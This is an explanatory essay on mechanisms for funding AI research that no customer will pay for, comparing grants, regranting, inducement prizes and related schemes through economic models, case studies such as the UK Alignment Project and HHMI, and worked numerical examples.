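# How to pay for AI research that no customer buys: grants, prizes, advance market commitments, focused research organizations and quadratic funding

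## Why does some AI research have no customer, and what can a funder do about it?

Research funding mechanisms are the rules by which governments, foundations and companies decide who gets money for research, when they get it and what they owe in return. Most AI research needs no special mechanism because companies pay for it, expecting to sell the result, but some has no such buyer. If someone worked out how an AI system should weigh the conflicting values of the people it serves, nearly everyone who lives alongside such systems would benefit, but the discoverer could charge almost none of them. Economists have studied this general problem since the 1960s, mostly with vaccines, aircraft and industrial processes in mind, and their tools only partly apply to AI.

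### Knowledge as a public good

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who do not pay. Street lighting is the textbook example, and knowledge is another. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 what this means for research. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, illustrate his argument with a wireless palmtop computer. The inventor pays to develop the design and build each unit, while a rival who copies the design pays only to build. The rival can therefore sell for less, and an inventor who foresees this may never start.

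A patent deals with the problem by giving the inventor the sole right to sell the invention for some years. This raises the price, so some people who would have gained from the invention go without it, a loss economists call deadweight loss. For some knowledge, even a patent would not help. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) gives the example of the discovery that DNA is a double helix: even if the law had allowed a patent on it, nobody could have collected a royalty every time someone used the fact. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem either, because a buyer cannot value information without seeing it, so the seller may have to reveal the secret in order to sell it. *Contracting for technological information* lists this difficulty among several. Research on values has both problems, because anyone can copy a good argument from the page, and the argument cannot persuade people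 until they have read it.

If an AI company's researchers make its model follow instructions more reliably, customers notice and the company earns more, even if competitors catch up within a year. If they work out whose values the model should serve, many of the people who benefit will never be customers, and customers may be unable to tell a well-founded answer from a convenient one. The company does need some answer, because users will ask its model about euthanasia whether or not anyone has settled the ethics. But once it has an answer that customers accept and regulators tolerate, it has little commercial reason to keep paying for the research.

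The publication record loosely fits this account. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI dating from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies' papers increasingly concentrated on model alignment, which roughly means making a model behave as intended, and on testing before release. According to the paper, only academic researchers now give attention to ethics and bias. However, paper counts don't measure spending, and a company may study these subjects without publishing. Research on bias, which looks for unjustified differences in how models respond, is also related to but distinct from research on whose values a model should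 serve.

Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* makes a similar case for technical safety research. It argues that commercial incentives are often weaker for foundational safety science than for capabilities and products, especially when the benefits are spread widely or arrive late, and it calls advances in that science a global public good. This is a funder's argument for its own programme, not a measurement. The programme is also about understanding and controlling AI systems, not choosing their values, though two of the 47 projects it features mention morality in their titles. Still, if the incentive is often weak for work that could make a product safer to sell, it is presumably weaker for work on values.

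### Push, pull and the mechanisms

A funder who wants to fill the gap can use push funding, which is paid before or during the work whatever the result, or pull funding, which is promised in advance and paid only for results. Schmidt Sciences offered push funding in its 2026 call for proposals, with grants of up to $1 million, and larger ones of $1 million to $5 million, for work lasting one to three years.

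If a project fails, the funder bears the loss under push funding, but the researchers bear it under pull funding, so the reward has to compensate them for that risk. Maurer and Scotchmer cite an estimate by the American drug industry's trade body that fewer than one in five drug development efforts succeeds. At that rate, a reward paid only for successes must be at least five times the average cost of an effort, or researchers would expect to lose money by trying.

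The main mechanisms are these:

- With a grant, the funder pays researchers in advance to carry out a proposal.
- With regranting, the funder gives chosen individuals a budget to award as grants on their own judgement.
- With an inducement prize, the funder announces a reward for whoever meets a stated goal first or best.
- With a recognition prize, such as a Nobel, the funder honours work already done, having set no goal beforehand.
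- An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy or subsidize a set quantity of a future product that meets a specification.
- A focused research organization (FRO) is a time-limited nonprofit whose full-time team builds one defined tool, dataset or method as a public good.
- Quadratic funding is a matching scheme in which the number of donors to a project counts for more than the size of their gifts.
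- With retroactive funding, the funder pays for finished work according to the value that it later turns out to have had.
- An impact certificate is a tradable claim on any retroactive payment that a project may receive.

Grants, regranting and FROs are push funding, while inducement prizes and AMCs are pull funding. Retroactive funding is pull funding only if researchers could rely on it when they began. Quadratic funding is a rule for dividing a pot of money, and it can be used before or after the work is done.

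The line between grants and prizes is less sharp in practice than on paper. The US National Institutes of Health pay in advance and do not withhold funds if the promised output fails to appear, so a researcher could, in Gallini and Scotchmer's phrase, "take the money and run." The prospect of another grant prevents this, because it depends on the results of the last one. A series of grants therefore works much like a series of prizes. Push funding can also be the best choice when the funder cannot observe effort. Rietzke (2015) found this in a model where the funder also doesn't know which researchers are good, and the result comes from the interaction of the two unknowns.

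### Wright's comparison of patents, prizes and contracts

Brian Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983) is the standard starting point for choosing among such instruments. It compares patents, prizes and research contracts, in which the funder pays for the work itself, as with a grant. Gallini and Scotchmer credit it as the first formal treatment of how unequal information should guide the choice.

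Funding research is easy when the funder and the researchers both know what a project will cost and what the result will be worth. The funder can then pick the projects with the largest benefit net of cost and pay on delivery, without a patent that would let the researchers charge a monopoly price. Funding becomes harder when researchers know things that the funder does not.

Challenge Works, a British organization that runs innovation prizes and so has a stake in the matter, summarizes Wright's findings. A prize works better than a patent when the funder has a good estimate of both the value of the result and the cost of reaching it, because the funder can then set a sensible reward and release the result to everyone. A patent is better when the funder knows little about either, because it leaves the decision to inventors, who know more and will lose money if they misjudge demand. Contracts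 suit predictable work that is likely to succeed, but prizes and patents both do better when costs are uncertain. Prizes work best on problems that are harder than routine work but short of a moonshot, where capable researchers are scarce.

Wright also saw a drawback in making rivals race for one reward. They repeat each other's work, keep intermediate findings secret, and may together spend more than the result is worth. Suppose a result is worth $10 million to society and a funder offers a prize of the same amount. Each attempt costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of success, independently of the others. If several teams succeed, a lottery picks the winner. With *n* teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. A third team raises that chance from 75% to 87.5%, which is worth $1.25 million and so justifies its cost. A fourth would add only $625,000, so three teams is the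 best number for society.

A team deciding whether to enter instead compares its cost with its expected winnings, which are $10 million × (1 − (1/2)ⁿ)/*n*. That figure stays above $1 million for up to nine teams, so nine enter and spend $9 million between them. The expected net gain to society shrinks to about $1 million, against $5.75 million with three teams. A purse of $4 million would have drawn exactly three, but to choose that amount the funder must know an attempt's cost and odds of success, which researchers usually know better. It can also be unclear how much of the spending on real prizes is duplication. Challenge Works counts the more than $100 million that teams spent on the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight as investment that the purse attracted, but under Wright's model some of it would count as duplication.

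Maurer and Scotchmer later objected that the model treats the ways of producing knowledge as common knowledge, which leaves out ideas that only one person thinks of. A sponsor can offer what they call a targeted prize, with a performance standard, when the need is well known. If the idea is scarce and nobody had stated the need before someone thought of it, the sponsor can only offer a "blue-sky" prize, in which judges have to recognize merit when they see it. Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, sort instruments by how well the funder knows its own needs and how risky the work is. They favour prizes when the funder can state the need but not the technology, and argue that the riskier the research, the more of the risk the funder should take on, by covering costs in advance or committing to a payment. Che, Iossa and Rey (2017), in *Prizes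 versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, derive a best scheme that combines a cash prize with a contract to carry out the project.

Wright recommends a patent when the funder does not know what a result is worth, because sales reveal its value. Michael Kremer's 1998 proposal also depends on the market. Rival firms would bid for a patent, and the government would use their bids to set the inventor's reward and then, in most cases, release the invention to the public. Chari, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2010), in *Prizes and Patents*, likewise look for ways to set rewards from market information. When research has no customers and no firm would bid for the patent, that information does not exist. A funder of values research must therefore use prizes, contracts and similar tools, even where Wright would recommend a patent.

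### The proof, the dataset and the values question

Three invented projects illustrate the differences. The first is a proof of a stated mathematical conjecture, written in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. The second is a dataset of moral judgements surveyed in fifty countries, free for anyone to use. The third is research on the values question of how an AI should act when the people it serves disagree about what is right.

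Only the last of these is a normative question, one about what ought to be done or valued, which measurement alone cannot settle. The dataset might show that most people in one country want a medical assistant to tell a patient's family the diagnosis and that most people in another do not, but it could not show whether the assistant should follow the local majority.

By Wright's reasoning, a prize seems to suit the proof, because the funder can state exactly what it wants and decide what that is worth, while mathematicians are better placed to judge the cost and the method. A contract seems to suit the dataset better, since survey firms know how to recruit respondents and translate questionnaires and can quote a price. For the values question, the funder cannot specify the answer, price the work or estimate the odds of success. The idea may also be scarce in Maurer and Scotchmer's sense,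 because the most useful contribution could be a way of framing the disagreement that no funder had thought to ask for.

### Why a result can be hard to verify

Wright's comparison depends on what the funder knows before the work begins. Pull funding also depends on what people can establish once the work is finished. Maurer and Scotchmer distinguish value that a third party can observe from verifiable value, which a court or another enforcer could confirm. No one can enforce a contract that ties payment to something unverifiable. Researchers who expect the funder to avoid paying will not start, and Gallini and Scotchmer note that it is easy to find reasons to withhold the money in their discussion of proposed vaccine prizes. A rough proxy for value may be enough for an enforcer, and a funder with a long record of paying may not need an enforcer.

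Sometimes the problem is that the evidence comes late. The dataset is worth having if developers use it and their systems behave better as a result, but that could take years to see. Waiting solves this problem if someone pays the researchers in the meantime.

In other cases the evidence is available but expensive to check. An auditor could re-interview a sample of respondents in each of the fifty countries and have new translators review the questionnaires. If the funder skimps on these checks, a team could complete the required number of interviews in all fifty countries but translate the questionnaires carelessly. Challenge Works reports a model by Galasso, Mitchell and Virag (2018) in which researchers who compete for a prize alone meet the measurable target and neglect whatever the rules could not measure. The remedy in the model is to let the winner keep a patent, so that profits reward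 quality, but a free dataset earns no profits.

The remaining possibility is that competent judges disagree about what counts as success. This is barely a problem for the proof, because once a program has accepted it, people can only argue about whether the formal statement captures the conjecture they cared about. The values question is much more open to dispute. Suppose one philosopher thinks an AI should defer to the majority of the people it serves, and another thinks it should above all protect the minority. Both can understand the same proposed answer and still disagree about whether it deserves the money. More time or a bigger budget for checking won't necessarily resolve the disagreement. The funder has to choose the judges, and that choice may largely determine which answer it rewards.

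## How do research grants choose, and do they leave room for open-ended work?

A grant funder makes its main judgement before the work begins, when it must decide from a proposal who is likely to produce something worthwhile. It doesn't need a legally enforceable definition of success, which helps with research on values. The Alignment Project is a useful example because its rules are public. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched this fund in July 2025 with money from governments, philanthropists and companies, to pay for research on making AI systems behave as intended.

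### From the call to the final report

*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, gave applicants six weeks, from 30 July to 10 September 2025, to submit an expression of interest. They had to describe the problem and their approach in at most 500 words, the deliverables and timeline in another 500, and the budget in 200, and list their five most relevant earlier outputs. Staff then had one week to choose a shortlist. Each shortlisted team had about four weeks to work with a "research sponsor", an expert who helped improve the plan and the budget. A separate panel assessed the full applications so that no sponsor would judge a proposal they had helped write.

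Successful applicants sign a funding agreement and are normally paid monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. At the end they submit a final report, which staff check against the agreed outcomes. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back if a team cannot finish and has no valid reason. This is still push funding, because a team that does the work and finds that its idea was wrong should still be paid. But researchers would struggle to keep the money without doing the work, even if they had no interest in a second grant.

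### The person, the plan and the cost

The Institute assesses proposals on five criteria, and a proposal must pass all of them. The first four are the plan's relevance, feasibility, innovation and "actionability", which means clear outputs and a way for others to use them. The fifth is whether the project is likely to succeed with the proposed team and budget. Applicants who cannot show that they have delivered relevant work before are less likely to be approved. A large budget does not count against applicants who can justify it.

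The dataset would fit this process best of the three test cases. Its team could name the fifty countries, quote a price per interview and set a milestone for each round of fieldwork. The team behind the proof could explain its strategy and point to earlier theorems, but couldn't promise the strategy would work. It would be harder to describe deliverables for the values question in 500 words.

That alone would not rule it out. The Institute accepts research papers as deliverables and has no preference between theory and experiment, so a philosopher could promise three papers and deliver them on time. But reviewers would learn little from that promise and would have to rely mostly on their opinion of the philosopher.

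### Why exploration needs tolerance of failure

Milestones also affect what researchers attempt. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who in each of two periods can shirk, use a familiar method with known odds of success, or try a new method with unknown odds. The new method at first seems less likely to work than the familiar one, but after one success it seems more likely to work.

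Suppose a researcher receives two grants in a row and can use either a familiar method or a new one for each. The familiar method succeeds 60% of the time. The new one has a 45% chance of being sound, in which case it always succeeds, and otherwise it always fails. Using the familiar method both times yields 1.2 successes on average. Trying the new method first, and returning to the familiar one if it fails, yields 1.23 (0.45 + 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.6). Over three grants the gap widens, with averages of 2.01 and 1.8, because the researcher can use a sound method again on each later grant.

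Now suppose the funder renews the grant only after a success. A researcher who tries the new method and fails gets no second grant in which to return to the familiar one. Over two grants, trying the new method first now produces an average of 0.90 successes, compared with 0.96 for the familiar method. A sensible researcher therefore uses the familiar method, and the funder never learns whether the new one works.

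A bonus for early success has a similar effect, because the familiar method is more likely to earn it. Manso found that the best scheme for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure, and pays well for long-term success. Rewarding failure can make sense in the model because people who try something new fail more often, so failure is a sign that they tried. The reward for later success discourages them from doing nothing. Manso also found that job security, a long-term commitment on pay and timely feedback were essential.

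The Alignment Project offers the feedback, typically through monthly calls with the research sponsor, but little of the rest. It recommends projects of 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if the Institute funds them directly, and does not promise a second grant.

Even a more patient funder would find Manso's scheme hard to apply to the values question. It could tolerate years of failed attempts, but it would also have to recognize long-run success in order to reward it, and competent judges may never agree that anyone has succeeded.

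### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The best-known test of these ideas is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), which compared American biomedical scientists under two funding systems. In the 1990s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appointed scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction and was lenient at the first review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, typically paid for specified projects, reviewed them more often and was less forgiving at renewal.

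The study followed 73 life scientists until 2006. HHMI had begun to support them in 1993, 1994 or 1995. They were compared with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers and 92 scientists with MERIT awards, which the NIH gives to highly promising projects, according to a blog post about the working paper, the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Make better science less limits longer time* (2009).

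HHMI picks scientists who are already doing well, so simply comparing them with NIH scientists would overstate the program's effect. Azoulay and his co-authors therefore gave more weight to NIH scientists whose records made them plausible HHMI appointees. They also compared the change in each group's output after the appointment, rather than its level. To measure novelty, they checked how often scientists started using new keywords to describe their work.

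The HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the controls, and their research moved in new directions. In the 2011 *RAND Journal of Economics* version, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output by an estimated 39% relative to the early-career prize winners, and output of papers in the top 1% by citations by an estimated 96%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. One would expect this mix of more failures and more big successes from Manso's model.

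The study cannot isolate the effect of tolerance, because an HHMI appointment also brings money and prestige. The selectors may also have noticed promise that a publication record doesn't reveal. The result concerns elite biologists, whose successes other biologists recognize and cite within a few years. Citations may be a worse measure of success in moral philosophy, where a heavily cited paper may be one that most readers think is wrong.

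### What the competition costs

Competing for grants also takes time that applicants could have spent on research. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) treats a grant round as a contest in which researchers put effort into proposals to outdo one another. Suppose another week of polishing would raise a team's chance of winning from 10% to 15%, and the grant is worth forty weeks of the team's time. The extra week is worth two weeks to the team, so it keeps polishing. Its rivals do the same, and everyone's chance returns to 10% after an extra week of work.

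Some of the work of writing proposals helps the funder rank them, and it can also improve the research. But Gross and Bergstrom found that when few applicants can win, the effort they waste may be comparable to the total scientific value of the funded research. If researchers also seek grants for promotion or prestige, a programme with few awards can even hold science back.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so about one applicant in thirteen won. If an expression of interest took one week of work, and each shortlisted applicant spent four more weeks on a full application, the applicants spent about 1,200 weeks in total, or some 26 working years. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year with overheads, the fund's £27 million pays for 270 years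 of work, so applying took about a tenth as much time as the grants pay for. If all 800 had written full applications, the figure would have been nearly a third. The time and salary figures are guesses, but they suggest that a short first stage saves applicants a lot of work.

Gross and Bergstrom propose a partial lottery as one remedy. Reviewers remove the weak proposals, and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. Applicants then gain nothing by polishing a proposal beyond what it needs to enter the draw. The funder gives up some of its ability to pick the best proposals, but it loses little if reviewers cannot reliably judge which of the remaining ones are better.

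The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used such a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. Liu, Choy, Clarke and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed the applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 63% accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants, but only 40% for other kinds of grant. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their application. This is evidence against the argument that lotteries save effort, although applicants who don't know how high the threshold is may polish their applications to be safe.

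Gross and Bergstrom also suggest funding researchers for past success instead of for proposals, much as HHMI does. That would eliminate almost all proposal writing, but it favours people who already have a track record, and few people have a long track record in research on what AI systems should value.

Fast Grants kept proposals but made them very short. Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu started the programme in April 2020 to fund Covid-19 research, with a form that took less than half an hour and a promised decision within 48 hours. In *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), they reported more than 260 grants worth over $50 million. In their survey of recipients, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, which would be high additionality. But recipients have reason to credit their funder, and few other funders could move that quickly in the first months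 of a pandemic.

In the same survey, nearly four in five recipients said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked. This suggests that ordinary grants hold many good scientists to work they would not choose for themselves, though it doesn't show that the changes would be improvements.

### Regranting

In regranting, a funder gives experts budgets and lets them pick the projects, without needing a panel or an open competition. Manifund, an American nonprofit, has used regranting for AI safety every year since 2023. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* describes budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 for these experts. Manifund reports that 13 of them gave away $2 million in 2025.

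Richardson, who works for Manifund, is most enthusiastic about a 2023 grant to the team that became Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Four regrantors gave it $143,200. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had mentored the team's leader and so knew things about him that outside donors would not. The team says the money let it start months earlier. Richardson thinks other funders would probably have supported it anyway, in which case the difference the grant made was mainly the earlier start.

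Manifund's estimate of the return is much bolder. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an organization with a $160 million grant, and Manifund calculates that its original stake has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million. That is more than the $5.2 million it has budgeted for regranting to date. But Manifund is measuring value by money raised, which is good evidence that a much larger funder came to share the regrantors' opinion and weaker evidence that the research is succeeding.

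One of the smallest grants came closest to funding normative research. In October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious and whether their interests could matter morally. The grant let Long spend five weeks on research when he would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A formal grant round could easily have taken longer than that. A year after the grant, Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.

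The evidence for regranting is still thin. Manifund chose these examples in posts that ask for donations, and there is no comparison group like the one in the HHMI study. Richardson reports some disappointments even among the successes. Two regrantors gave $9,000 towards a 2024 survey of AI safety research, which got about half as many upvotes on the forum LessWrong as the previous edition. A planned version for policymakers never appeared, and one of the regrantors was less sure than Richardson that the grant had been particularly good.

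Regrantors also get much of their private information from personal ties, which helps researchers they already know, like Long. But a philosopher in Lima whom no regrantor has met would probably do better with an open call.

### How much has gone to normative work?

The Alignment Project announced its first grants on 20 February 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports 60 projects in 8 countries and over £27 million in funding. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average would be about £450,000 if all the funding went to these projects.

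The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* states that projects supported by the fund should address how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even if they attempt them, or how to design systems that do not attempt them. Neither question is about what an AI system should value. The Institute accepts non-technical proposals that fit its priorities, so a philosopher could apply, but a proposal about AI values would fit them only loosely.

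The announcements give no figure for normative work. The Institute highlighted three projects to show its portfolio's range: one on an AI system whose reasoning is easier to inspect, one on economic theory applied to controlling AI, and one on more predictable training. Stanford University's *MSE faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* adds a mathematical model of misalignment and a study of what data AI agents need to reflect honest human preferences. *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics, adds a project on designing interactions between people and AI. The study of preferences comes closest to the values question, but such data don't settle what a system should do when people's preferences conflict. Six projects out of 60 are too few to establish the share of normative work, though given this scope it is probably small.

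In February, the government said that a second round of the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* would open in the summer. By August, according to the project's page, applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the Institute expected to run other academic grant programmes. Researchers who had planned on a second round now have to look elsewhere. This falls far short of the long-term commitment needed under Manso's model.

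In June 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google.org and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) invited proposals on the safety of many AI agents interacting with one another. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) put the sum at up to $10 million. The four priority areas are all technical: test environments, the science of agent networks, secure infrastructure for agents, and oversight. These topics leave little room for normative work, but its share won't be known until the awards are announced. Applications closed on 8 August, and awards are due in the autumn.

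The selection criteria are more promising. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists "philanthropic fit", meaning that a market, coordination or incentive failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. Research on values would easily meet that criterion, but would have more trouble with the requirement for well-defined milestones and deliverables within one or two years. Schmidt Sciences normally funds projects longer than a year through a series of one-year gifts, and each later gift depends partly on progress towards the goals in the proposal. A researcher who discovers halfway through that the original question was badly framed may therefore have to explain this to the funder.

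OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI came much closer to the values question. In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. It suggested questions such as when a system should criticize public figures and how it should present disputed views. Each team had to test a prototype with at least 500 people and publish a report by that October.

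One winner, the Meaning Alignment Institute, had a chatbot interview people about the values behind their opinions and arranged the answers in a "moral graph" showing which values participants considered wiser than others. Another team used language models and voting theory to condense many written opinions into a short list of statements that represented the participants fairly.

In a broad sense, all $1 million went to work on values. But the teams were building and testing procedures, so they could promise a prototype, a number of participants and a report within months. A moral graph records which values the participants endorsed, but does not settle whether an AI should act on them. Someone still has to argue that this procedure, with these participants, should have authority over the system, and the programme's short deadline left little time for that.

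The programme also illustrates Gross and Bergstrom's warning. Nearly 1,000 applicants competed for the ten grants. If each spent a week applying, the total was more than 20 working years, while the $1 million in grants pays for seven or eight at the cost assumed earlier. Even at two days each, applicants would have spent more time than the grants could fund.

### Does company money steer the agenda?

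Companies helped pay for all three programmes. Critics can object that a company can influence research by choosing which questions get money, even if it never interferes with results. OpenAI's gift of $7.5 million, about £5.6 million, is roughly a fifth of the Alignment Project's fund. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of already-vetted projects the fund can support. It also says that independent teams should pursue conceptual and blue-sky ideas that may not match any one organization's plans.

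The timing supports OpenAI's account of the first round. Applicants had written their proposals the previous autumn, in response to a call issued before OpenAI joined the coalition, and experts had already reviewed them when OpenAI announced its gift. Still, the rules allowed funders more influence than OpenAI says it used. The application guidance let each coalition member score proposals by its own criteria, and CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, directed up to $1 million to Canadian research.

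A company can also affect the agenda by choosing which fund to support. OpenAI's gift enlarged a fund for technical safety research but did nothing comparable for research on values. That is a reasonable use of the money, but if several companies make the same choice, technical questions will get a growing share of independent research even if no one interferes in how grants are selected. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropies set up in 2023 with over $10 million, has a similar focus. The grants in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* include evaluations of cybersecurity risks and of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

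Google DeepMind has a more direct role in the multi-agent call. It produced one of the three papers that inspired the call, and it considers the applications with the other funders. The other two papers came from ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, so the company did not set the agenda alone.

Democratic Inputs went further into values than the other two programmes, and it was the only one controlled by a single company. OpenAI wrote the question, chose the ten teams and did not commit to acting on their findings. In January 2024 it set up a team to build public input into its models, so it did not ignore the results. But a grantee that concluded that OpenAI should not be the one to decide these rules would have had to rely on OpenAI to act on that conclusion.

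## When do inducement prizes work?

Unlike a grant, an inducement prize lets researchers decide for themselves whether to take part. The funder does not have to rank proposals, and someone no reviewer would have picked can still win. But the funder cannot be sure that anyone suitable will enter, or that there won't be too many or too few entrants.

### The decision to enter

Suppose a funder will award $1 million to one of the entrants, who all have the same chance of winning. Entering costs each of them $60,000, perhaps six months of a researcher's time. With 16 entrants, each can expect to win $62,500 on average, slightly more than the cost. A seventeenth would lower that to about $58,800, so entry stops at 16. Together the entrants spend $960,000, and 15 of them win nothing.

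Real prizes often go unclaimed. Challenge Works describes a study by Lakhani and colleagues in which outsiders solved about 30% of 166 scientific problems that company laboratories had failed to solve and then opened to them. If entrants think there is a 30% chance that anyone will win, the $1 million prize is worth $300,000 to them as a group, and at most five will enter.

A prize can also attract no entrants at all. Suppose an attempt costs $60,000 and each entrant has an independent 5% chance of solving the problem, with a lottery to pick the winner if several succeed. With a $1 million purse, even a lone entrant would win only $50,000 on average, so nobody enters. A $1.5 million purse would attract ten entrants, with a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. A funder that had offered $1 million might wrongly conclude that nobody was interested in the problem.

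These figures assume that entrants can find $60,000 and wait for their reward, which many researchers can't. Backers might put up the money in return for a share of the winnings. If they want an average return of twice their stake, because most of these bets lose, only eight people can enter. Without backers, the contest is open only to people with savings or an employer who pays them anyway. The funder could give shortlisted entrants a stipend, but it would then pay some people who fail, as it would with grants.

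Kay's 2011 study of two space prizes, which Challenge Works summarizes, shows why investors may back a team. Teams kept their patents, so investors could hope for income after the contest. The winner of one contest, the Ansari X Prize, secured a $250 million contract with Virgin Galactic shortly afterward. A team that plans to give its dataset away can't offer investors a similar prospect of income.

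### A target or a deadline

A funder can reward the first entrant to reach a target or the best entry by a deadline. The Ansari X Prize used the first format, offering $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable crewed spacecraft to suborbital space twice within two weeks. A first-to-target prize can stay open until someone succeeds, and it rewards speed. The funder has to define the target exactly, because it will owe the money to whoever meets it first, even if the result is disappointing in other ways.

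Even a fairly precise target can lead to a dispute. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for an instrument that could measure longitude. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s, but a bitter argument over the conditions followed, and he had to wait until 1773 for partial payment (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas 2011, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*).

If a prize goes to the best entry by a deadline, its goal can be vaguer, because the funder only has to decide which entry is best. The funder therefore needs judges, and entrants have to guess what the judges will value. The funder may also pay for a poor entry if the others are worse.

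Some prizes have goals that are only partly measurable. The $10 million Progressive Automotive X Prize was for a car that could travel the equivalent of 100 miles on a gallon of petrol, which engineers could measure, but it also had to be a car that people would buy and factories could build. Murray and colleagues (2012) found that such goals were hard to specify and that organizers often revise the rules during a contest. According to Challenge Works, revising the rules can make organizers look biased, but never changing them leaves no room for unexpected discoveries.

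The Royal Agricultural Society of England combined a deadline with a minimum standard. In 1877 it offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind cut corn into sheaves. The judges tested the entries in a field and withheld the medal because none worked well enough. A year later they awarded it to the American inventor Cyrus McCormick for an improved machine. Under this arrangement the funder does not have to reward bad work, but entrants must trust the judges to set the standard fairly.

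### A century of farm machinery

The same society's records provide the main statistical evidence on whether inducement prizes produce more invention. Brunt and colleagues matched data on 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards at its annual shows between 1839 and 1939 with British patents. Because the society normally announced its prizes a year ahead, they could check whether a type of machine attracted more entries, and led to more patents, in years when the society had offered prizes for it.

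Prizes attracted competitors. Doubling the prize money for a category was associated with 7% more entrants, and each extra medal with 12% more. The number of cash prizes mattered more than their size. Doubling the number at the same average value was associated with 23% more entrants, but raising the average value brought in no more people.

The effect on patents is much harder to find. It is detectable only between 1856 and 1872, not over the whole century. In those years, the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a schedule fixed in advance. An extra medal was associated with 8% more patents in a category, while doubling the cash was associated with less than 1% more. An extra medal was also associated with an 18% increase in patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, which suggests that these patents had some commercial value.

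Brunt and colleagues trust the rotation years most, because waves of invention are unlikely to have followed a three-year rota. At other times the society could choose areas where invention was already speeding up, and its prizes would then seem to cause patents that were coming anyway. But this bias should have made the effect look larger outside the rotation years, and Brunt and colleagues found no effect then. They suggest that rotation may have worked better because inventors had longer to prepare. The result could also be partly due to chance, since it depends on fewer than twenty shows and about ten categories of machine.

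Some of the extra patents may have come at the expense of other inventions. The 2011 working paper concludes that redirected effort cannot explain the increase, but the abstract of the journal version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), allows that it explains part of the increase. Inventors may also have delayed their patents to coincide with a show, or patented machines they would otherwise have left unprotected.

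The medals probably worked because they helped sell machines. The average cash prize was only about a third of the sale price of one winning machine, so the money alone could not have repaid the cost of developing it. But a manufacturer could advertise the society's approval to farmers, who bought his machines for years afterwards.

Medals are a cheap incentive for the funder only if someone else values them. When no customer buys the research, a medal can't reward the winner through higher sales. A mathematician might still use one to get a better university job, but the team behind a free dataset may find fewer employers who care about it.

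### How many people should compete?

Economists have often advised funders to limit how many people can enter a contest, because people try less hard when they are less likely to win, but many sponsors let anyone compete. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested both approaches with data from TopCoder, which runs programming contests.

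"Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests" analyzed 9,661 TopCoder contests on 645 problems. Hundreds of programmers worked on the same problems for 75 minutes, but each competed mainly against the others in a virtual room of at most 20. TopCoder's software scored the solutions automatically. Room sizes varied, mostly between 15 and 20, partly because some people signed up but didn't appear. The study could therefore compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, after adjusting for skill.

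Each additional competitor lowered the average score, typically 283, by about five points. But a funder usually needs only one good solution. If five people attempt a hard problem and each has a 10% chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. If 15 people enter and the extra competition reduces each person's chance to 8%, the overall chance still rises to 71%. On an easy problem, where two competent people would almost certainly succeed, more entrants would discourage the others and barely raise the chance of success.

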